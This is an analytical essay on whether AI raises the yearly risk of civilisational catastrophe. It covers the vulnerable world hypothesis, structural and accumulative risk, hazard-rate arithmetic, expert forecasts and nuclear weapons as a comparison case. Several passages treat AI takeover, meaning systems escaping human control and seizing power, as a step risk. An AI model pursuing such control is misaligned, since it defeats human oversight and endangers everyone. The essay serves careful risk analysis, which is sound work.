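# Does AI raise the background risk to civilisation more than earlier technologies did? How to judge the claim, and what would count as evidence

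## What background risk is, and why AI might raise it

Background risk is the total yearly chance of a civilisational catastrophe from war, epidemics, volcanic eruptions, technological failures and anything else that could bring down organised society. Researchers who study such catastrophes have mostly treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a separate cause, picturing a highly capable system that escapes human control. But AI could also raise background risk without taking over, by making epidemics, wars and large outages more frequent or leaving societies less able to recover from them.

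### The terms

A civilisational catastrophe is an event that ends or severely sets back organised human society worldwide, whether or not humanity dies out. Background risk is the chance that one happens in a given year from any cause, like the chance that a house burns down in a given year, however the fire starts. A shock is a harmful event that may grow into a catastrophe, like a pan of oil catching fire on the stove. Fragility is the tendency for a shock to turn into a collapse, as in a house with timber walls and no smoke alarm. Resilience is the opposite, and fire doors and an extinguisher increase it. A risk factor makes catastrophes from other causes more likely without being a catastrophe itself, as a long drought does by drying the timber and lowering the pressure in the hydrants.

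The threshold for a severe setback is a matter of convention. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets it at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, use the death of 10 per cent of the population as a rough benchmark. With about 8 billion people alive, these percentages equal roughly 1.2 billion and 800 million deaths. Other authors write about existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship that kills comparatively few people, but not a terrible collapse from which humanity recovers. An argument about one of these outcomes may therefore not apply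 to another.

"Risk" is ambiguous too. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) separates four uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. Background risk is a probability. It depends both on hazards, such as asteroids, and on how the global network of trade, politics and infrastructure would respond to them. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that early research on global catastrophes often equated the risk with the hazard and neglected the response. AI could change the hazards, the response, or both.

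### State risk and step risk

A state risk is a danger that builds up for as long as a condition lasts, while a step risk comes with the transition from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the distinction to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids pose a state risk because, if nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The total danger from a step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no presumption for or against postponing the transition.

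An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is a step risk because the danger arises during the transition to having systems capable of it. If people get through that transition with the systems under control, most of the danger is over. A world with more frequent epidemics is a state risk because the danger recurs every year, and surviving ten years does not make the eleventh any safer. The possibility of a takeover would raise yearly risk for a limited period, while more frequent epidemics would raise it for as long as they continued. The fragility argument, which holds that AI raises background risk by adding shocks or by weakening society's capacity to absorb them, is mainly about this lasting kind of increase.

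The EA Forum entry associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, and gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. The association is loose, since nuclear arsenals are man-made but endanger everyone for as long as they exist. If the fragility argument is correct, AI is another exception, because it would bring both a one-off danger during the transition and a lasting one afterwards.

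### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives the best-known account of how technology could make catastrophe the default. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

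He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition. States cannot watch their territory closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly.

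Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type 1, "easy nukes", small groups can cause mass destruction. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, a small fraction of people would have used such bombs and destroyed many cities. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much it can destroy. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might well survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. This difference is much of the reason biology gets so much attention in debates about AI.

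In the Type 2 vulnerabilities, ordinary incentives lead people to cause devastation. In Type 2a, "safe first strike", a powerful actor gains by using a devastating capability. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had a reasonably secure means of nuclear retaliation, partly because an attacker could not expect to eliminate their submarines. If those submarines had been easy to track, each government would have had reason to strike first. In Type 2b, "worse global warming", a great many actors each do slight harm for money or convenience, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom imagines a more sensitive climate, in which emissions that would warm ours by 3°C cause 15 or 20°C of warming.

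The last type is Type 0, "surprising strangelets", in which a technology has a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident. The name refers to a hypothetical physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter. A real miscalculation makes such a flaw easier to imagine. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

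Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, that would not make catastrophe inevitable. He lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two.

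The fragility argument can hold even if no invention comes close to being a black ball. Suppose an invention raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. It would double background risk but still count as grey by Bostrom's standard. A society can also grow fragile without any dangerous invention, by tying its essential systems too closely together.

AI might also change how fast people discover new technologies. AI Impacts, a research group, presents an argument called "catastrophic tools", which assumes that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, five years before the discovery of fission. A surge of intelligent effort might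 produce several such ideas in quick succession. It might also produce vaccines and detectors, and Bostrom allows for vulnerabilities that close again once protection becomes affordable. Faster discovery would therefore not necessarily raise the yearly risk.

### How AI came to be seen as a risk factor

Early work on catastrophic risk from AI centred on superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, and on how to give it goals compatible with human ones. By 2016, some researchers were already considering other sources of risk. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), a chapter first presented at a Cambridge conference in 2016, treats existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability (weakness inside human systems) and exposure (the contact between the two). One of its examples is AI-enhanced surveillance, which may help to catch someone engineering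 a pandemic. It may also give a totalitarian regime precise targets for repression, or reveal nuclear forces that a rival had counted on keeping hidden. The same capability may therefore lower one risk and raise two others, which makes its overall effect hard to judge.

Such effects are commonly called structural risk, a term from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Analysts at the time divided harms from AI into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer. They give the example of European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, governments had to mobilise rapidly and on an all-or-nothing basis because railway timetables interlocked, and this contributed to the outbreak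 of war even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also use the example of an avalanche, where they suggest it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence. If AI allows one state to track another's missiles and submarines, a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate may escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They leave open how plausible this scenario is, and they note that AI could also change structures for the better. Structures also influence AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car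 had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency brake.

None of this determines how large the harm could be. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) connected it to the largest outcomes using Ord's notion of an existential risk factor, a situation that may not itself destroy humanity's potential but raises the probability that something else will, or weakens the response. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not come close to causing extinction but could push the combatants to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that AI systems already in use could also be a risk factor, through their effects on the balance of power and on the security of information. For instance, a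 growing sense of an AI arms race could hamper international cooperation on dangers unrelated to AI. They present this as a hypothesis and state that they do not aim to assess AI's net effect.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause a catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, a single abrupt event causes it, typically brought about by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies and political institutions until a triggering event causes a collapse from which they cannot recover. She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", whose initials stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that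 existed before 2025, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and fabricated material has made rational public debate nearly impossible.

A scenario like this shows how the parts could fit together, but it doesn't make them likely. Damage accumulates only if it outpaces repair. In Kasirzadeh's sketch of the process, fragility zigzags upward, with partial recoveries along the way. Only measurement can show whether real societies follow the same trend.

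In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) breaks a closely related idea into three claims that a critic can challenge separately. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact to make the whole worse than the sum of its parts. The claims are HARMS (AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm), INTERACTION (these harms together will do much more damage than they would separately) and CATASTROPHE (the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe). Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit, so the model does not depend on an AI takeover. The argument depends most on INTERACTION, because a list of separate harms, however long, gives no reason to expect a total far above their sum.

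Bales compares his exercise to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail, where a failure deserves attention if it is plausible enough. For that purpose he leaves out ways AI could help, such as strengthening cyber defence more than attack, and he accepts that a full evaluation would have to show that the benefits do not prevent the harms. This is a reasonable way to look for dangers, but it cannot show whether background risk has gone up or down. Bales also notes that accidents happen without AI, so AI makes things worse only if it causes more accidental harm than the systems it replaces. The same reasoning applies to background risk as a whole, which has to be compared with a counterfactual baseline, the yearly chance of catastrophe there would have been without AI.

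### The fragility argument in steps

Put together, these accounts support an argument of the following form.

1. The yearly chance of a civilisational catastrophe depends on how often serious shocks occur and on how likely a society is to let a shock grow into a collapse.
2. AI makes some shocks more frequent or more severe, or makes societies more fragile.
3. Some of these changes affect shocks large enough, or systems important enough, to bear on a worldwide collapse.
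4. AI's protective effects do not cancel them.

Conclusion: background risk is higher with AI than it would have been without it.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it implies that a count of incidents cannot establish the conclusion by itself. If shocks came twice as often and each was half as likely to end in collapse, background risk would stay the same.

Few people would deny premise 2 in some form, since it requires only some harmful effect. The serious disagreement begins with premise 3. A rise in fraud or short outages harms the people affected but may have no effect on the risk of an event that kills hundreds of millions. Supporters of the accumulative view reply that everyday damage to trust and institutions leaves a society unable to cope with a rare large shock. They need evidence linking the small harms to the large one.

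Premise 4 is the least explored, partly because Bales, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, set the benefits aside. The premise also has to hold over time. Attackers may benefit from a new capability before defenders adapt to it, in which case the added risk would be temporary. For the rise to be lasting, the harmful effects must persist after both sides have adjusted.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

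People who discuss the fragility argument often treat three claims as one: that AI raises background risk, that it does so more than earlier technologies did, and that this determines what policymakers should do.

Showing that AI raises background risk requires comparing the world with AI to what the world would be like without it. History is only a source of clues for this comparison.

Comparing AI with earlier technologies requires the same kind of estimate for each of them. AI could raise the risk without raising it more than they did, and nuclear weapons may have added more. Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) examines the move away from superintelligence towards misuse, great-power war and the erosion of values by competition. A reader, summarising it in the comments, wrote that it was unclear why any of these should be specific to AI, as opposed to any important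 technology. AI Impacts records a similar objection to a different argument for AI risk, that it fails to show AI to be unusually dangerous among desirable technologies. Such objections challenge only the claim that AI is exceptional, and AI may still raise the risk even if they are right.

Even a firm estimate that AI had doubled background risk would not show that a given law reduces the risk, or that the reduction outweighs the law's drawbacks. Remedies can create dangers of their own, as the surveillance example from Liu and colleagues illustrates. Bostrom's hypothesis points towards far stronger policing and global governance, but he cautions that his considerations need to be combined with others before anyone can draw definitive policy conclusions. A government may also have good reason to regulate AI because of fraud or unsafe products, whether or not AI raises the chance of catastrophe.

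These differences determine the order in which to test the claim. The first step is to state it as a yearly probability, because no evidence could disprove a vaguer version. The second is to examine the record of earlier technologies and the reasons to expect AI to be worse or better than they were. The third is to review the evidence on AI itself, in essential services, biology, cyber security, war and public decision-making, and to judge how far each finding should move an estimate. Policy comes last because it depends on the size of the effect as well as its direction.

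## How to state the claim as a yearly probability

To put a number on background risk, analysts use the hazard rate, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is therefore:

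1 − (1 − h)^T

A risk of 0.2 per cent a year comes to 9.5 per cent over 50 years, and 0.4 per cent a year comes to 18.2 per cent. Both rates are illustrative, but they show how a yearly risk that seems negligible adds up within a lifetime.

### The two factors in the hazard rate

The hazard rate has a contribution from each kind of shock. To find it, multiply the shock's yearly rate, r, by the chance, p, that such a shock grows into a catastrophe. Adding up the contributions gives:

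h = r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + r₃p₃ + …

The sum is accurate as long as the contributions are small. The figures below are invented to show how it works.

| Kind of shock | Yearly rate | Chance it grows into a catastrophe | Contribution to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe epidemic | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| War between great powers | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Widespread failure of power or communications | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
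| All other shocks | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Total | | | 0.20% |

AI can move either factor in any row, up or down. If it doubled the rate of widespread outages, everyone would notice, but h would rise only from 0.20 to 0.21 per cent. If it instead left the number of wars unchanged but raised the chance that a great-power war ends in catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent, h would rise to 0.30 per cent, and people might notice nothing until a war broke out. If AI-designed vaccines halved the chance that a severe epidemic ends in catastrophe, h would fall from 0.20 to 0.18 per cent.

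The rows are not independent, because a change in one can raise the second factor in another. A power failure, for example, is more dangerous during a war. Bales's INTERACTION claim, that the harms from AI do much more damage together than separately, would enter the calculation through this dependence. To avoid counting a catastrophe twice, an analyst can assign it to the shock that started it.

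Security analysts often divide risk into three parts instead of two. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers by Reddie, Stephenson and Lim, uses threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers who acts, why, and with what capabilities. Vulnerability covers where systems are open to failure, manipulation or misuse, and consequence covers the scale and duration of the harm. In the briefing's example of cyber attacks, AI increases the threat by reducing the time, cost and expertise that a sophisticated operation requires. The vulnerabilities are complex digital systems and people who fall for targeted deception. The consequences can spread between connected systems or lead governments to misread each other in a crisis.

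Threat mostly determines the rate of shocks, and consequence mostly determines whether a shock grows. Vulnerability affects both, because a weak system lets more attacks succeed and lets the damage spread. The three-part scheme suits deliberate attacks better than accidents or volcanic eruptions, which have no actor behind them, while the two-factor formula covers all three.

### Why the answer depends on the period

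A constant hazard rate is a simplification, and AI may well change the rate over time. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the risk to 1 per cent a year for ten years, after which better medicine, monitoring and diplomacy keep it at 0.1 per cent a year. The table compares this path with two constant rates.

| Period | 0.2% a year throughout | 0.4% a year throughout | 1% for ten years, then 0.1% |
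|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 50 years | 9.5% | 18.2% | 13.1% |
| 90 years | 16.5% | 30.3% | 16.5% |
| 200 years | 33.0% | 55.1% | 25.2% |

If the rate without AI would have been 0.2 per cent, AI makes the next 50 years more dangerous and the next 200 years safer. The two paths cross at about 90 years. Two people could agree on every yearly figure and still disagree about whether AI raises the risk, because one is thinking of the next 50 years and the other of the next 200. The claim therefore has to specify a period. It also has to give the expected path of the hazard rate, since a ten-year rise and a permanent one call for different evidence.

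### Published baselines

The firmest published figure is for a narrower risk, human extinction from natural causes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high the yearly probability could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate μ is constant, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is about one in ten, so they conclude that the true rate is probably below that too.

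Only a surviving species can do this calculation, so a long history may reflect luck, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this problem in several ways and found that it usually makes little difference. If extinction rates had been very high, the rare lineage that survived to develop science would typically have done so early, and so would have a short history. The bound would be badly wrong only if developing science takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they find implausible.

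Their figure excludes man-made dangers by design. Researchers have had to rely on judgement to estimate a total that includes them. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord considered each danger in turn and put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, about risks up to 2100. Participants gave individual forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent. The median forecasts for extinction were 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters.

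Published figures become easier to compare as yearly averages, although the conversion below spreads the risk evenly, which the forecasters did not claim.

| Estimate | Outcome | As published | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction from natural causes | Below 1 in 14,000 a year, likely below 1 in 87,000 | Below 0.007%, likely below 0.0012% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 over a century | 0.18% |
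| Tournament experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 20% by 2100 | 0.29% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity | 9% by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | 6% by 2100 | 0.08% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% |

The two groups in the tournament differ by a factor of more than two on catastrophe and about six on extinction, and months of argument did little to bring them together. These differences are as large as the effect many people want to detect. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 0.12 per cent without AI and another puts it at 0.29 per cent with AI, the difference may come entirely from the forecasters. It is better to ask the same person for both numbers and take their ratio.

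None of these totals can serve as the counterfactual baseline, because they already include AI. Ord's one in six contains a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human goals. If the dangers are independent, removing it leaves about 7 per cent over the century. Even that may include wars or epidemics that AI would make more likely. The tournament has the same problem, and it ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so its participants had seen little of what AI systems can now do.

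After Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risk in 2022, the United States government commissioned RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It treats AI partly as an amplifier of other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which is close to the fragility argument. It also lists possible damage from AI to government, the economy and infrastructure, and a loss of human control. Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk overall has been increasing, but that the uncertainties about AI are too large for them to determine with any confidence how much it has changed the risk.

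They chose to describe how each danger could unfold rather than build the assessment around probabilities. The evidence supports a numerical estimate for some dangers. Geological records, for example, suggest that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. For AI, they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They argue that comparing such different processes by multiplying probability by consequence would hide more than it revealed.

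This is a serious objection to quoting a single figure, and a reader should distrust any estimate of AI's effect on h given to two decimal places. It is a weaker objection to using the formula. Willis and colleagues prefer causal descriptions, but the causes they describe still have to affect the rate of shocks or the chance that shocks grow, and writing down both factors shows which one lacks evidence. For example, the rate of supereruptions is fairly well known, but the chance that one would bring down civilisation is a guess. Humans survived the most recent one, in New Zealand 26,000 years ago, but no organised society has ever faced one.

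### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

Moving faster through a dangerous period, like the one in the path with ten bad years, might reduce the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it often does. They consider extinction and equally permanent losses, a narrower category than civilisational catastrophe. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and the chance of surviving depends on cumulative risk, the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time.

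If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, cumulative risk grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast technology develops. Stopping at today's level of technology would have the same result, because the hazard rate would stay above zero permanently. If the rate does fall fast enough, faster development reduces cumulative risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level.

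This gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so the government spends more on protection. The hazard rate can then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets's hypothesis that inequality rises and then falls as countries grow. In the model, long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people become richer.

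For a simulation, they set today's hazard rate at 0.1 per cent a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 65 per cent, and a sudden advance equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These results illustrate the model and are not forecasts. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

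The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we live in a temporary "time of perils" after which risk will drop. According to an online *Summary* of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for that view, but objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology itself. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 version that Alex Holness-Tofts co-wrote, concludes that Aschenbrenner's paper should not change people's views much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model withstands Thorstad's criticism because it lets new technology raise the hazard rate directly.

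The dispute is now about one of their assumptions, that a society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on protection. This is plausible for diseases, where money buys vaccines and detectors, but less clear for a weapon that any small group could build, since even unlimited spending might not stop every group.

The result also applies only when all technologies speed up together. If AI accelerated the design of pathogens more than the production of vaccines, faster progress could raise cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which uneven acceleration makes a catastrophe certain. The result also doesn't cover step risks, where each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, as in Russian roulette. In that case, inventing faster only brings the same dangers sooner, while stopping could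 avoid some of them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours moving quickly even more strongly, but he uses a different measure, which compares the risk from superintelligence to people alive today with their risk of dying from any cause, including old age. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. When he allows for safety research that lowers x over time, the best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow.

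Bostrom's result depends on the size of the background risk. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death rate of about 2.5 per cent, more than ten times the illustrative 0.2 per cent for civilisation. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs background risk against a one-off risk from superintelligence. In that model, waiting is worthwhile until each year's proportional improvement in safety falls to the yearly background risk. Suppose the chance of a safe transition is 90 per cent. With a background risk of 0.2 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 0.2 percentage points. With a risk of 2.5 per cent, the extra year must add more than 2 points. Someone concerned with the survival of civilisation can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still favour a much longer wait.

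Survivors of a catastrophe may also have to repeat a dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but the survivors would have to live through nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again. The extra risk of a permanent loss is the chance of such a setback multiplied by the chance of failing on the second attempt. Suppose that the chance of a civilisational catastrophe over 50 years is 9.5 per cent, that nine in ten such catastrophes are recoverable, and that repeating the dangerous century carries Ord's one-in-six risk of permanent loss. Recoverable setbacks would then add about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a permanent loss. An estimate that counts only extinction leaves out this added risk and the deaths in the setback itself.

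### Common mistakes

Many people who make the claim confuse a one-off risk with a continuing one. Suppose that an AI takeover has a 10 per cent chance of happening during a ten-year transition and no chance afterwards. The yearly risk is then about 1 per cent for ten years and zero for the next ninety. Averaging it over the century gives about 0.1 per cent a year, which understates the risk during the transition tenfold and implies a risk afterwards that doesn't exist. It is worse to assume that the 1 per cent a year will continue after the transition, because that puts the risk over the century at 63 per cent instead of 10.

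Double counting can inflate a total just as badly. In a study announced online in *New paper*, 272 AI experts were asked about 24 kinds of risk from AI. For 18 of these, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10 per cent if business continued as usual. Treating the 18 as independent would give a chance of at least 85 per cent that one or more occurs. But the categories can overlap, since a single AI-assisted attack on a power grid might count as a security failure, a malicious use and a loss of human control. The study also counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina caused a loss of that size, so the study's figures cannot be added to estimates of the chance that civilisation collapses.

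The same error is possible with an amplifier. A nuclear war that breaks out because AI made submarines easy to track should be counted only once in the total. An analyst who gives AI its own row and also raises the row for war has to make sure the AI row contains only risks that the other rows leave out.

Statements of the claim most often leave out a counterfactual baseline, which is the risk there would be without AI. Comparing today's risk with that of 2015 does not isolate AI's effect, because relations between the nuclear powers, biotechnology and the climate have also changed. Willis and colleagues' finding that global risk is rising does not isolate it either, for the same reason. The claim also has to specify which world without AI is the baseline, since a world that never developed AI differs from one in which development stopped last year.

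A usable version of the claim might be that the chance of an event killing at least a tenth of the world's population between 2027 and 2077 is 1.5 times what it would have been had AI stayed at its 2020 level. A critic who thinks the ratio is 1.1 or 0.8 is then disagreeing about a specific number. Forecasters have already answered similar questions about man-made epidemics, estimating the risk with and without a particular development.

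## What earlier technologies did to background risk

Whether AI seems unusually likely to raise background risk can depend on which earlier technologies it is compared with. Earlier technologies look dangerous if the comparison group is nuclear weapons and leaded petrol, but safe if it is vaccines and refrigerators.

### Choosing the comparison class

A comparison class is the group of past cases that an analyst uses to judge a new one. The analyst should decide which features matter before naming any technology, to avoid picking cases that suit a conclusion. For background risk, the features that matter are those that affect the two factors in the hazard rate. The rate of shocks depends on how many people can use a technology to do great harm and how easily governments can restrict it. The chance that a shock grows depends on how much damage one use can do, how heavily essential systems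 rely on the technology, and how long harm can build up before anyone notices.

The class should then include every major technology that scores high on any of these features, whatever happened afterwards. Modern farming belongs in it because billions of people depend on it for food, even though it has made famine rarer and a list based on famous disasters would leave it out.

The cases also have to be narrow enough to have a clear effect. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That is a reasonable guide to how much AI might change, but the industrial revolution led to both mass vaccination and nuclear missiles, so it can't be counted as simply raising or lowering risk. Cases can also overlap. Most power stations have burned fossil fuels, and an analyst has to count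 the resulting warming against either electricity or coal, but not both.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons introduced a new kind of shock. Willis and colleagues judge that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* lists eight estimates, all made since 2000, of the annual chance of nuclear war. They range from 0.28 to 2.21 per cent, partly because some count any nuclear attack and others count only a larger exchange.

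Estimates for the largest wars are lower. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median forecasts were equivalent to 0.11 and 0.05 per cent a year respectively.

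These figures are mostly intuition. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) describes a 2005 survey that asked 79 specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Even the people who managed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis disagreed. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later said it was at most one in a hundred.

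We can infer little about the annual risk of nuclear war from its absence since 1945. The chance of 81 years without one is about 80 per cent if the annual risk is 0.28 per cent, and still 16 per cent if it is 2.21 per cent.

Near misses provide more data. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which someone came close to using nuclear weapons. In 1979, American warning staff mistook a training tape for a real attack. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm, and in 1995 Russian operators mistook a research rocket for a missile. Lewis and colleagues conclude that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Bennett instead counts 12 cases in which leaders used, or may have considered using, nuclear weapons, and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

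Thirteen incidents in 41 years is about one every three years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the yearly risk was about 0.3 per cent, and the chance of avoiding nuclear use in all 13 was 88 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the yearly risk was about 3 per cent, and the chance of avoiding it was 25 per cent. The list is therefore better evidence of how often dangerous incidents occurred than of how likely each was to end in nuclear use.

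Nuclear weapons may also have prevented wars by making them too dangerous to start. The American government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review supported this view with a graph in which war deaths, as a share of world population, were lower after 1945 than at any earlier time since 1600. Scouras reports that he and his colleagues could not reproduce the graph, and that a corrected version shows post-war death rates similar to those of many earlier periods. Quiet periods also tend to follow major wars, so a lull after 1945 might have occurred without nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons may still have made great-power wars rarer while making each one far more dangerous, but we cannot tell from the death figures which effect is larger.

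The wider effects of nuclear weapons took decades to emerge. A 1962 test produced an unexpectedly large electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment. The public first heard in 1983 about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Researchers still disagree about it. 80,000 Hours found that, for the same imagined war with 100 small bombs, one group of models gave cooling of 1 to 2°C and another gave no more than 0.5°C.

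Arms control has reduced the number of nuclear weapons. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let it inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The treaty expired in February 2026, and China is reluctant to join the replacement that the United States wants. SIPRI expects the long decline in warheads to reverse.

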